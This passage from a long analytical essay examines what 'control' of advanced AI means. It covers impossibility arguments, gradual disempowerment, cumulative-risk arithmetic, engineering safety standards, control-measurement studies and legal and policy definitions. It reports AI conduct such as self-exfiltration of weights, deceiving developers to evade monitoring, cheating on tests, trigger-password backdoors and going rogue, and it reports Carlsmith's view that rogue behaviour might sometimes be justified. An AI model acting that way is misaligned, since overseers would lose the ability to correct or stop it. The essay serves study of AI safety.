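He leaves out five stronger aims:

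- *Safety at all scales* is the ability to build even the most powerful AI possible safely. He thinks people shouldn't try to plan for that now, because the first safe superintelligences could help with it, or warn that they can't find a way.
- *Fully competitive safety* is the ability to stay safe while keeping up with the most reckless developers. He asks only that safety be cheap enough to prevent a loss of control under the competition that actually exists. Reckless developers also have reason to fear losing control, so others may be able to persuade them to take more care.
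- *Permanent safety* is security from loss of control for ever. To Carlsmith, seeking this looks like an attempt to control the future too tightly.
- *Near-term safety* is security for the first few decades or so. He leaves it out to concentrate on the technical problem, and adds that some ways of stabilising the world would require a frightening amount of central power.
- *Complete alignment* means that AIs fully share the values people would hold after ideal reflection. The usual argument for it is that nobody could restrain or correct a superintelligence, so its goals would have to be exactly right from the start. He doesn't take that for granted.

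Carlsmith's standard doesn't require safety to be permanent, so someone could solve the alignment problem in his sense even if several arguments in earlier sections are right. Yampolskiy's "perpetual safety machine" and Ellen and Landry's claim about the long term are both about safety that has to last indefinitely.

But solving the problem might not save anyone, because, as Carlsmith acknowledges, one company could solve it when another company's rogue AI is already loose and can't be stopped. His plan to get help from the first superintelligences also requires that they want to keep their successors safe and correctable. Getting them to want this is one of the hardest parts of corrigibility, so his standard is still hard to meet, though easier than Yampolskiy's.

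### Control without obedience

If control means getting the outcomes people choose, proofs about obedience do much less to show that control is impossible. Yampolskiy's paradox is the clearest example. Nothing an AI could do would fulfil the order "Disobey!", so the order describes an empty set of states and isn't a goal under Chin and colleagues' definition.

The containment theorem also matters less under this definition. It shows that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will do harm, but people can reliably get what they want from systems that nobody has certified. A delivery company can't prove that its drivers are honest and doesn't steer their trucks, but it gets parcels delivered by using wages, rules and bonuses. Chin and colleagues suggest that humanity might similarly keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI.

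To have control, people still need something to respond to their choices, even if it isn't the AI. An AI might run a town's water supply, keep the water perfectly clean and ignore everything the residents tell it. The residents would be safe, but they wouldn't be in control, because they would get the same clean water whatever they chose. They would be in control if they could get a different supply when they wanted one, perhaps by hiring another supplier.

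This definition of control also doesn't answer Yampolskiy's worry about the intelligence gap. If a superintelligence had goals that conflicted with ours, it could stop us from getting what we want however we defined control. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that if an AI could completely undermine human oversight, no amount of control over our own institutions would be enough. Their advice is more useful for AI that disrupts people's plans than for AI that tries to defeat them.

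### Obedience without control

People could also lose control of outcomes while every AI follows its instructions. Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs reacted to each other until a book cost more than $23 million. This could happen if one program always matched its competitor's price and the competitor's program always charged 25% more. A $100 book would then pass $23 million after 56 rounds, and neither bookseller could sell it, even though both programs had followed their instructions.

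Either bookseller could fix this in a minute. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process that would be much harder to stop. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well today because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't work without people. A government funded by taxes needs its citizens to be productive, and one that relies on human soldiers has to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd.

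If AI did nearly all the work, governments and companies would no longer need people in this way. People's deliberate influence would weaken too, because strikes would achieve nothing and consumers without wages would have little to spend. As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

Competition between companies and between countries could bring about this outcome even if nobody wants it, as in Aguirre's argument. Solving the problem in one area can also make it worse in another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people have money again, but they now rely on a government that doesn't need them.

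Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two results, either of which could happen while each AI does exactly what its owner asked. In *relative disempowerment*, people may become richer while their share of influence shrinks towards zero. In *absolute disempowerment*, which Kulveit and colleagues think could end in human extinction, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

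Whether this counts as loss of control depends on the definition:

- Under Chin and colleagues' definition it does, because people can no longer get the outcomes they choose.
- Under Carlsmith's it doesn't, as long as people handed over power voluntarily and no AI went rogue. He agrees that the result could still be bad, and warns that AIs already running the army and the police would find it easier to go rogue later.
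- Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their scale because it is too uncertain for their method. Measuring harm by economic cost would also miss much of it, since the economy could be booming while people lost their influence over it.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that governments will stop serving people once they no longer need them. Retired people do little paid work, yet many governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But officials, soldiers and police officers in these countries are still human and can refuse orders, and there is not yet an example of a country where AI has replaced them too. The rentier states show only a tendency, and Kulveit and colleagues think that people can still intervene.

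*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument does depend on AI becoming better and cheaper than people at nearly every job, and on people failing to coordinate in time. Kulveit and colleagues expect coordination to be difficult because companies that profit from AI would use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

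It may also be hard for people to take the work back later, because they lose skills they don't use. Chin and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people worked on fraction problems, some with an AI assistant. After the researchers removed the assistant without warning, those who had used it solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for those who had never had it. The experiment shows that a helpful AI can leave people less able to manage without it, though it can't show whether a whole society would forget how to govern itself.

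### Whether people should control AI

Nyholm (2023), in *A new control problem?*, asks when complete control over robots and AI is unambiguously good. He notes that Bostrom and Russell write as if people should have as much control over AI as possible. Self-control is usually a virtue, but control over other people often isn't, and slavery is the extreme case. Nyholm suggests that it may be wrong to want complete control over a robot made to resemble a human being, because of what that control would represent. But if an AI is more like an extension of its user's own mind, controlling it could be a kind of self-control, and so a virtue.

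According to Chin and colleagues, a 2023 reply by Vacek defends limited but considerable control over AI. This seems reasonable, since even considerable control over a person is sometimes right, as when a parent grabs a toddler at the edge of a busy road. Vacek's position also fits well with defining control by outcomes, because people can get what they choose without an AI that obeys every order. Nyholm's doubts are about complete control, so he could accept much of this.

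Carlsmith raises a more serious worry, which doesn't depend on a robot's appearance. He thinks AIs might well be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. If they are, confining, altering and deleting them for human convenience could be a grave wrong. He can even imagine cases in which an AI would be justified in going rogue. He still wants people to learn how to prevent rogue behaviour, because he bets that having this ability is better than lacking it. He treats when to use it as a separate question.

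Control over outcomes can be bad for other people as well as for AIs. Chin and colleagues note that a government could use AI to strengthen its control at its citizens' expense. Their definition doesn't judge whether a goal is good, and Carlsmith's definition doesn't either. A totalitarian regime that used superintelligence mainly to do harm would still have access to its benefits, so under Carlsmith's definition it could count as having solved the alignment problem.

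## Whether partial control is enough

Most people who hope to control advanced AI don't expect their control to be complete, certain and permanent. They would settle for partial control, which falls short on at least one of the four points from the first section: which systems it covers, which outcomes it secures, how likely it is to hold and how long it lasts.

Some of these gaps are worse than others. If people can stop an AI from killing anyone but can't choose which jokes it tells, the outcomes they can't control hardly matter. Leaving some AI systems uncontrolled could matter a great deal, because if 99 developers control their AI and the hundredth doesn't, the hundredth AI might be enough to cause the disaster. Control that lasts only thirty years could be enough if people use the time to find something better. Carlsmith hopes the first safe superintelligences will help in roughly this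 way.

The main dispute is about the probability of failure and the period considered. The probability depends on the period, because a chance of failure that seems tiny over one year may be large over a thousand.

### The case against partial safety

Yampolskiy thinks that people may well control some kinds of AI in some situations, but that partial control will usually not be enough. He thinks the best they can hope for is "Safer AI", which isn't good enough when humanity could die out, because then "there is no such thing as partial safety".

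One of his reasons is that he expects society to reject mistakes by machines even if machines make fewer than people do. Another is that safety is hard to measure even in ordinary software. He thinks that, at best, we could tell a perfectly safe system from one that is about as safe as an average person doing the same job.

Yampolskiy's most important reason is that nobody gets a second chance after an existential disaster. The study *Why They Disagree* reconstructs his argument from a podcast and compares it with that of a more optimistic guest, the AI researcher Yann LeCun. In the reconstruction, Yampolskiy contrasts existential risk with cybersecurity, where people can recover from mistakes, and adds that formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it.

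LeCun expects people to develop AI gradually and find countermeasures as they go. For example, a personal AI assistant could block another AI's attempts to manipulate its owner, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

According to the study, both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people will be able to recover from its failures. LeCun's argument works if the early failures are small enough to learn from. That has been true of most technologies, but an AI that understood its situation might avoid small failures and wait until it could overpower people.

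Even if Yampolskiy is right that there will be no second chance, it doesn't follow that the risk has to be zero. There is "no partial safety" in the outcome, since humanity either survives or doesn't, but the probability of survival can be higher or lower. A skydiver whose parachute fails has no second chance either, yet she still has good reason to choose a more reliable parachute.

Yampolskiy could reply that a skydiver risks only her own life, and only for a few minutes. The first point is a reason to demand a much lower risk from AI than from parachutes. The second is a bigger problem for partial control, because if people run the same small risk often enough, disaster becomes almost certain.

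### How small risks add up

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% every year. The chance of getting through 100 years without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%. For 1,000 years it is 36.8%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the yearly risk from AI stays constant like this, Yampolskiy's pessimism about permanent safety is justified.

Now suppose the risk shrinks, as in the earlier example of an AI that modifies itself. If it starts at 0.1% a year and falls by a tenth each year, it never reaches zero, but the yearly risks add up to no more than 0.1% / (1 − 0.9) = 1%, however many years pass. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be greater than this sum, so the chance of never having one is at least 99%.

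A falling risk isn't always enough to prevent a catastrophe. The risk could be 0.1% in the first year, half of 0.1% in the second, a third of 0.1% in the third, and so on. The yearly risk then approaches zero, but the sum of the risks grows without limit, so a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

| Yearly risk | No catastrophe in 100 years | In 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0% |
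| 0.1% divided by the number of the year | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0% |
| 0.1%, falling by a tenth each year | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The middle row is the safest choice for more than 12,000 years, but the wrong choice for anyone who requires safety forever. In that row, the chance of a catastrophe reaches 50% only after a number of years about 300 digits long. So a proof that an AI will eventually fail may have no bearing on any period that people care about.

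The last row meets Yudkowsky's standard of a "bounded low cumulative failure probability", and the first two don't. The passage Yampolskiy quotes also gives a second way to prove impossibility, by showing that nobody can reliably tie an AI's goals to the results its programmers want, because the AI's picture of the world keeps changing. Both proofs are about whether people can *know* that the AI is stable, and an AI could have a low total risk without anyone being able to tell.

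To show that Yudkowsky's standard is out of reach, it would be enough to show that the risk never falls below some fixed level. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, derive a rising risk from an assumption of this kind. If each of N independent actions has a probability p of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

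If each of a million actions has a one-in-a-million risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Shu and Wei use this to warn organisations that a low error rate doesn't mean a low overall risk. The warning is sound, but they assume, without showing it, that the average risk per action must stay above a fixed minimum.

Their formula does show that it isn't enough for AI to become more reliable, because the risk per action has to fall faster than the number of actions grows. If the risk per action halves every year while the number of actions triples, the yearly risk grows by about half each year.

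The formula also assumes that each action brings an independent chance of failure. Suppose instead that an AI's design has a 1% chance of having a fatal flaw, and that without the flaw the AI never fails. The total risk is then 1%, whether the AI acts once or a trillion times. But if the flaw exists, every copy of the AI has it, and the copies may all fail together.

Nobody knows which of these patterns advanced AI would follow. Developers may find and fix flaws faster than new ones appear, or each generation of AI may bring dangers that the last one didn't have. Arithmetic alone can't answer this version of Ellen's question about whether we can have as much control as we need.

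### What engineers call safe

In the encyclopedia entry *Safety Engineering*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes *absolute safety*, where harm is certain not to occur, from *relative safety*, where harm is unlikely but possible. Engineers can approach absolute safety but only achieve relative safety. Hansson considers both ideas useful, and says that experts and the public often misunderstand each other because they confuse the two. Yampolskiy and his critics misunderstand each other in much the same way.

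Industries define safety in the relative sense. Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, uses the International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, a state in which aviation risks are reduced and controlled "to an acceptable level". The standards bodies ISO and IEC similarly define safety as freedom from risk that isn't tolerable. Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, found that people also often use "safe" in comparisons in everyday language, which counts against an all-or-nothing meaning. Yampolskiy makes such a comparison himself when he writes of "Safer AI".

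People have to choose what level of risk is acceptable. According to the Open University, some risks are so high that they are clearly unacceptable and others so low that they are negligible, and most of the debate is about the risks in between. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, describe tolerability as willingness to live with a risk to secure certain benefits. So even a very small risk from AI could be intolerable if people could get most of the benefits without taking that risk.

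Some industries put numbers on this. Designers of large passenger aircraft aim for each type of catastrophic failure to happen no more than about once per billion flight hours. In the United States, a long-standing benchmark for nuclear reactors is at most one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of operation. If 400 reactors only just met that benchmark, there would be such an accident about every 25 years. The two figures are hard to compare because one is per flight hour and the other per reactor year, and the accidents differ too. *Probabilistic safety goals for nuclear power plants*, a report from the Swedish regulator Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten, treats comparison between industries as a separate problem.

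Aviation and nuclear power have what Yampolskiy calls partial safety, and most people accept it. But they accept it for accidents after which people are still alive to investigate and improve the next design.

It is also doubtful that anyone could work out such a number for advanced AI. Decision theorists call a situation one of *risk* when the probabilities are known, as in roulette, and one of *uncertainty* when they aren't. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) argues that engineers always face some uncertainty. For example, they can't put meaningful numbers on how people will react to an untested design; drivers with better brakes have been known to drive faster. His other examples include unexpected failures in complex new software and types of failure that nobody has foreseen. All of these apply to AI. Niklas Möller's thesis *Safety and decision-making* (2006) goes further and makes uncertainty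 about our own knowledge part of the concept of safety. On that view, an AI with a low but unknown risk is less safe than one whose risk people know to be low.

Testing can't easily show that failures are rare enough. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a billion tries, people need about three billion tries without a failure, and the tries have to resemble later use.

Engineers usually avoid this problem by combining several barriers. If each of three barriers fails once in 1,000 tries, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion. About 3,000 successful tests of each barrier can then support an estimate that would otherwise require billions of tests. But if there is also a one-in-100,000 chance that something defeats all three at once, the true risk is about 10,000 times higher than the calculated one. A fire can disable several of a power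 station's safety systems at once, and an AI trying to get past its barriers could defeat them all deliberately.

Hansson advises against relying on the number. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and a calculation that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. He thinks a good engineer would include the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation might be wrong. The same doubt limits how low any estimate of AI risk can go. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis is mistaken, and a 10% chance of disaster if it is, the risk is at least 0.1%, even if the analysis gives one in a billion.

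### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that engineering standards rule out advanced AI altogether. Yao says safety-critical engineering depends on listing every way a system can fail, but people use machine learning precisely where they can't list all the rules. Yao therefore concludes that a system that is both AI and safety-critical is "a logical impossibility".

The conclusion follows if both definitions are right, but engineers don't require a complete list of failure mechanisms. Hansson explains that they use safety factors, such as building a bridge to hold twice its maximum load, partly to protect against mechanisms nobody knows about. Yao's definition would also exclude bridges from safety-critical engineering.

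The definition of AI has a similar problem. People use machine learning because they can't list the rules for doing a job well, but they may still be able to list the rules for doing it safely. For example, nobody can write down how to recognise every object in a warehouse, but a device that cuts a robot's power when it crosses a painted line needs only one rule. Yao's argument is much stronger for requirements such as "don't manipulate people", which have no comparable boundary, and it is less clear what would give an AI the safety margin that extra steel gives a bridge.

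Yao also claims that the argument applies to tolerable risk, not just perfect safety. Society tolerates worse accidents only if they are rarer. Risk analysts express this with the rule F·N^α ≤ k, where F is how often an accident may happen, N is how many people it kills, k is a constant and α is at least 1. Suppose a country accepts an accident that kills 100 people at most once every ten years. With α = 1, it would accept one that kills eight billion people at most once every 800 million years.

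Yao infers that the acceptable error falls to zero as AI becomes more capable, but the proof assumes that the possible damage grows without limit. If the worst outcome is the death of everyone alive, the acceptable risk in this example stops falling at one in 800 million per year, which is extremely demanding but not zero.

The most mathematical part of the case is about how hard it is to check whether an AI is perfectly safe. Suppose an AI reads the values of m true-or-false variables and acts safely exactly when a given logical formula of those variables is true. The AI is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for all 2^m combinations of values. No known method can quickly check this for every formula, so no known method can quickly check each such AI for perfect safety.

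Yao extends this result to small error rates. An AI that is unsafe for even one combination has an error rate of at least 2^−m, so for any tolerance below 2^−m, checking is as hard as before. Yao then says that this covers a tolerance of one in a billion for any sufficiently complex system. But the proof covers that tolerance only up to m = 29, because 2^−m shrinks as m grows and is already less than one in a billion at m = 30. Even at m = 29, there are only about 537 million combinations, and a computer can try them all.

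For larger systems, it may still be hard to determine exactly whether an AI's error rate is within the tolerance. But random tests can distinguish an AI that makes no errors from one with an error rate well above one in a billion. Yao's best reply is that random tests are the wrong standard. A capable AI with bad goals would search for the rare situations in which it could do harm. It might also behave well until it received a secret password, which random tests would almost never contain. A low average error rate is therefore reassuring only if nothing is searching for the exceptions, and the same is true of the small error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues concede.

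Yao also argues that safe AI systems make up a set of size zero among all possible ones, so training will never find one. Yao's own experiment doesn't fit this claim. Of 50,000 simple systems chosen at random, 186 (0.372%) had an error rate below 1%. If the safe set had size zero, random choice would almost certainly have found none. The result does show that safe systems are rare, but training can find rare systems, such as those that can play chess.

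A theorem by Yao is meant to extend results about perfect safety to small error rates, but one step in its proof is backwards. Every system that meets a strict tolerance also meets a looser one, but the proof assumes the reverse. Proving that no system can meet the strict tolerance therefore doesn't prove that none can meet the looser one.

Yao writes of logical impossibility but later says that the paper "is not a declaration of impossibility". The paper ends with three options: limit AI to what people can verify, accept some risk, or invent systems that are safe by construction. The first two are forms of partial control, and Dalrymple and colleagues are already working on the third.

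### Keeping irreversible decisions with people

Shu and Wei propose partial control that covers only some outcomes. People would make sure that no AI can do anything irreversible by itself, instead of trying to prove that it always decides correctly. Nuclear command systems are similarly meant to prevent a single failure from starting a war.

To measure who is in charge, Shu and Wei define the *control mass* of a person, institution or AI as the product of four numbers:

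- how many decisions it makes in a given time
- the average impact of each decision
- how many places each decision takes effect in
- the share of its decisions that take effect without anyone else having a real chance to reverse them.

Whoever has the greatest control mass is in charge. Their theorem is that this will always be a human institution if three conditions hold at all times:

1. No AI has authority over decisions that are very costly to reverse, such as using weapons or releasing software that spreads by itself.
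2. No AI directly controls critical resources, such as large computing clusters, energy systems, bank accounts or privileged passwords.
3. An AI's authority to expand its own abilities and permissions grows no faster than a limit that outsiders set and review.

This result is attractive because people can check much of what it requires. For example, it is far easier for a hospital to find out which of its systems can change a drug dose without a doctor's signature than to prove that an AI's advice is always right.

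The theorem, though, adds little to its conditions. Its proof is that people stay in charge because they have to authorise irreversible actions, release critical resources and approve any expansion, which the conditions already require. The proof also covers only these areas, although the theorem is about an AI's whole control mass. Suppose an AI makes a million small decisions a day, each with an impact of 1, and 1% of them take effect without review. Its control mass is 10,000, twice that of a ministry that makes ten final decisions a day with an impact of 500 each, even if none of the AI's decisions is costly to reverse.

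The third condition limits only how fast an AI's authority can grow, so the total has no upper bound unless the reviewers also set one. If authority may grow by one unit a year, it could grow by 1,000 units in 1,000 years.

Irreversible decisions may also be hard to identify. A town can reverse any one decision to replace a worker with AI, but after ten thousand such decisions it may have nobody left who knows how to run the water supply.

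The conditions are about authority, which people grant. An AI that steals a password gains access that nobody granted, and the theorem assumes that this never happens. The design therefore still depends on good security, which could be the hardest part against a superintelligence.

Shu and Wei acknowledge a different threat, that organisations will remove the limits themselves. A company might first let an AI make recommendations, then carry out low-risk actions, then use more tools and handle exceptions, and finally have its own passwords. Each step saves time and money. As the company cuts staff and redesigns its work around the AI, going back becomes more expensive every year. People may still sign off on each decision, but Shu and Wei warn that a signature means little if the person has no time, information or real alternative. The theorem requires its conditions to hold at all times,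 and Shu and Wei's own account of how companies behave gives reason to expect that they won't.

### Measuring control of language models

Some researchers have begun to measure how much control people have over existing AI by asking which states an operator can reach, an idea from control theory. An early example, *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), tested whether a short prompt could make a language model produce the correct next token (a word or part of one) for passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia text. For over 97% of the passages, a prompt of at most ten tokens worked. This shows that a suitable prompt usually exists, but not that an ordinary user would think of it, or that prompts can steer a whole conversation.

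*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to whole conversations. It counts an outcome as controllable if users can reach it from a large enough share of starting points, which lets researchers measure partial control. For example, if users can get a five-word sentence after three of four possible opening messages, five words is a controllable length when the required share is 75%, but not when it is 90%.

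In their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models to write stories with a given level of formality, from 0 to 1. Another model scored each story. If the score didn't match the requested level, the user's next message gave both numbers, for up to five turns. They called a model fully controllable if users could reach every level, to within 0.1, from at least 90% of the starting points.

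None of the three models passed when the request included no examples. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B passed by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still didn't. The models often overshot, turning a story that was too casual into one that was much too formal.

A model can pass this test without doing what users ask, because the test only requires that some request produce each level of formality. Users might have to ask for 0.2 to get 0.5. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured how far the results were from the requests. In a separate test that gave Qwen models no examples, larger models were more controllable, but even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing levels at random. When image generators were asked for between 0 and 20 objects, the best one was typically wrong by 3.5.

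These models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best AI can do. Cheng and colleagues also stress that their guarantees apply only to the prompts, models and scoring method they tested.

The mathematics behind the guarantees is more general, and it shows what this kind of test could do for safety. If a model produces some outcome with probability p in each conversation, the chance of missing it in m conversations is (1 − p)^m. With N possible outcomes, the chance of missing any that are at least this likely is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, researchers need

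m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

Cheng and colleagues suggest dividing a model's outputs into two regions, safe and unsafe. With N = 2 and δ = 5%, 368 conversations are enough to find any region that the model enters at least 1% of the time. Finding a region that it enters once in a billion conversations would take about 3.7 billion conversations.

Users could steer a fully controllable model into the unsafe region from almost any starting point. For safety, however, people want a model that stays in the safe region whatever anyone types. Testing a sample of prompts can provide evidence of this only for the kinds of prompt in the sample, and an attacker can search for short, strange prompts that ordinary users would almost never write.

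## How laws, official reports and developers define control

Governments and AI companies mostly ask developers to keep risks acceptable or to stay able to intervene. They rarely ask for the complete control that Yampolskiy considers impossible, and some of their documents use "control" without defining it. Their wording can determine whether a company may release a model or has to report an incident.

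### Law in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act places special duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models. They can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Every signatory has to assess four risks, including loss of control, which the code defines as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

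Losing any one of these three abilities seems to count as losing control. Corrigibility centers on being able to modify a model and shut it down, but this definition also requires being able to direct it. A company that could always switch its model off, but couldn't get it to follow instructions, would have lost control in this sense. Stix and colleagues conclude that some existing failures arguably qualify. For example, if an AI cheats to get a high score on a test, its user can't reliably direct it to do the task.

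Signatories to the code set their own criteria for acceptable risk, usually as measurable levels of capability, and add a safety margin in case they have misjudged the model or someone gets around its safeguards. They may go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise they have to add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict or withdraw it. They don't have to prove that the model is controllable. The code lists quantitative safety guarantees, which Dalrymple and colleagues want for all powerful AI, only as one example of a possible safeguard.

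This is a tolerable-risk standard like those in aviation, except that aviation regulators usually set the target themselves. Under the code, each company proposes its own criteria and has to justify them to the EU's AI Office. The judgement doesn't have to hold for ever, because companies reassess a model throughout its life and normally send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months.

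The code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The code therefore can't ensure that everybody's AI stays under control, which is the problem Juliano's theorem is about.

The word "reliably" is the weakest part of the definition because the code sets no number for it. One company could call a model reliable if it fails to follow one stop order in a thousand, while another might allow only one failure in a million. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) makes a related criticism, that the AI Act assumes human oversight is effective and that neither the Act nor the code clearly defines what oversight requires.

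California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its list of definitions doesn't include "control" or "loss of control" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Legislators instead defined the harm. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. One listed kind is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers must report certain *critical safety incidents* within 15 days, including any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury.

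Suppose a model copied itself to computers outside the company that developed it and hurt nobody. In California this wouldn't be a reportable loss of control, because that requires a death or injury. The company might still have to report it if the model had deceived the company to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under the European code, it is a serious cybersecurity breach if a model removes its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained network), and a company that has signed the code has to report this within five days even if nobody is hurt.

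SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. They also have to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law doesn't set a maximum risk, so a company that accepted a high risk and described it honestly could comply.

A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 defines loss of control far more broadly. As Stix and colleagues quote it, the definition includes an AI that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming" or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, this covers a chatbot that writes 600 words when asked for 500. The list ends with unpredictable behaviour "so as to be harmful to humanity", and it isn't clear whether the harm condition also applies to the earlier items. If it doesn't, the bill's notion of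 control is close to Yampolskiy's explicit control, and by his "Disobey!" paradox every AI would be out of control.

### What official reports mean by losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which experts wrote to inform governments, reserves the term for much worse events, in which the AI is no longer under "anyone's control" and getting control back would be "either extremely costly or impossible". It separates these scenarios from today's cases of AI behaving in ways nobody intended.

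The previous edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left unclear whether a loss of control counts if people could reverse it, but only with great difficulty. Under the new wording, it counts if reversing it would be extremely costly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still uses the older phrase.

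The two documents also treat gradual change differently. The Singapore definition includes people passively ceding control to AI, so it could cover the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The international report calls this *passive* loss of control and discusses similar scenarios separately, under risks to human autonomy. Its section on loss of control covers the *active* kind, in which AI systems themselves undermine control.

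"Anyone's control" is a weak requirement because control by any person satisfies it. If a criminal stole a model and it obeyed him, the developer would have lost control of the model, but the criminal would have control of it. Even if the theft were disastrous, it would not be a loss of control by the report's definition.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the report's definition while noting that researchers haven't agreed on one. Gruetzemacher argues that governments need an emergency plan for situations where regaining control would be extremely costly, but have to prevent those where it would be impossible. Even in those cases, people might survive but be permanently marginalised, rather than go extinct.

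The report uses "impossible" for a situation in which people have already lost control and can't get it back, while Yampolskiy argues that nobody can build a controlled superintelligence. Unlike a mathematical impossibility, the report's kind depends on circumstances. Gruetzemacher thinks better security, such as physical shutdown controls on energy systems, could make an otherwise impossible recovery possible, though very expensive.

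The international report finds that computer scientists "cannot yet provide robust, quantifiable assurances" that AI will avoid specific harmful behaviours. The word "yet" makes this a gap in current knowledge, and the report doesn't endorse the claim that control is impossible. The gap is still a serious problem for the European code, because a company that can't measure a risk well has to rely heavily on judgement when it decides that the risk is acceptable.

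### Appeals for human control

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement doesn't define "safely" or "controllably".

It requires agreement among scientists rather than proof. Scientists can agree without a proof, as they do about the dangers of smoking, and a proof might not persuade them if they doubted its assumptions. But they can't agree that a superintelligence would be controllable until they agree on what "controllable" means. Carlsmith might find that a system met his standard, while Yampolskiy would reject the same system because its safety wasn't certain and permanent.

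The vagueness makes the statement easier to sign, because people with different definitions can all support it, but it also leaves unclear how long the ban would last. If control has to be complete and Yampolskiy is right, scientists could never honestly agree that the condition had been met, and the ban would be permanent, as he wants. If partial control is enough, better engineering could meet the condition and end the ban.

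Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) describes the two sides' accounts. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

Neither phrase defines control. "Always" is the strongest possible time requirement, but the Chinese phrase doesn't specify which people should be in control or what they should be able to do. The arguments about permanence would matter a great deal if it meant certain control of every future AI, but much less if it meant that an official can switch off each system in use.

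Voice of America reported in November 2026 that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been more specific, saying the leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. A person can also be involved in a decision without controlling it. For example, an officer who has two seconds to approve each target can hardly examine the decision.

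### What developers aim for

AI companies' safety policies cover their own models, and several concentrate on warning signs. Chin and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's 2025 policy discusses models that could undermine human control. Meta's 2026 policy focuses on how the company might fail to understand or oversee its AI. Its examples of worrying abilities include doing AI research independently, recognising when it is being tested, and behaving differently when monitored. xAI measures tendencies such as deception and flattery.

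This is risk management rather than proof. Abilities and tendencies are different kinds of evidence, because a model may be able to evade a monitor but never do so, or may have a strong tendency to deceive but lack the skill to succeed. A company that measures only one can therefore misjudge how much control it has.

A company may also use more than one definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework guides its own approach to severe risks. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. That is reasonable if the company's own standard is stricter than the law, but a risk that is acceptable under one document may not be acceptable under the other.

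Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, published in January 2026, describes a disposition the company wants Claude to have. Claude should be "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period of development. Claude may disagree with people and refuse to help with something it considers wrong, but it shouldn't resist correction by lying, sabotage or escape.

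This is close to corrigibility as Soares and colleagues define it, but far from explicit control, because Claude doesn't have to obey every order. Anthropic gives this kind of safety priority over Claude's other ethical judgements because training might have given Claude mistaken values without anyone noticing. Carey and Everitt's result about ignoring requests to stop supports this reasoning. The constitution states Anthropic's aims, but it isn't evidence that training has achieved them.

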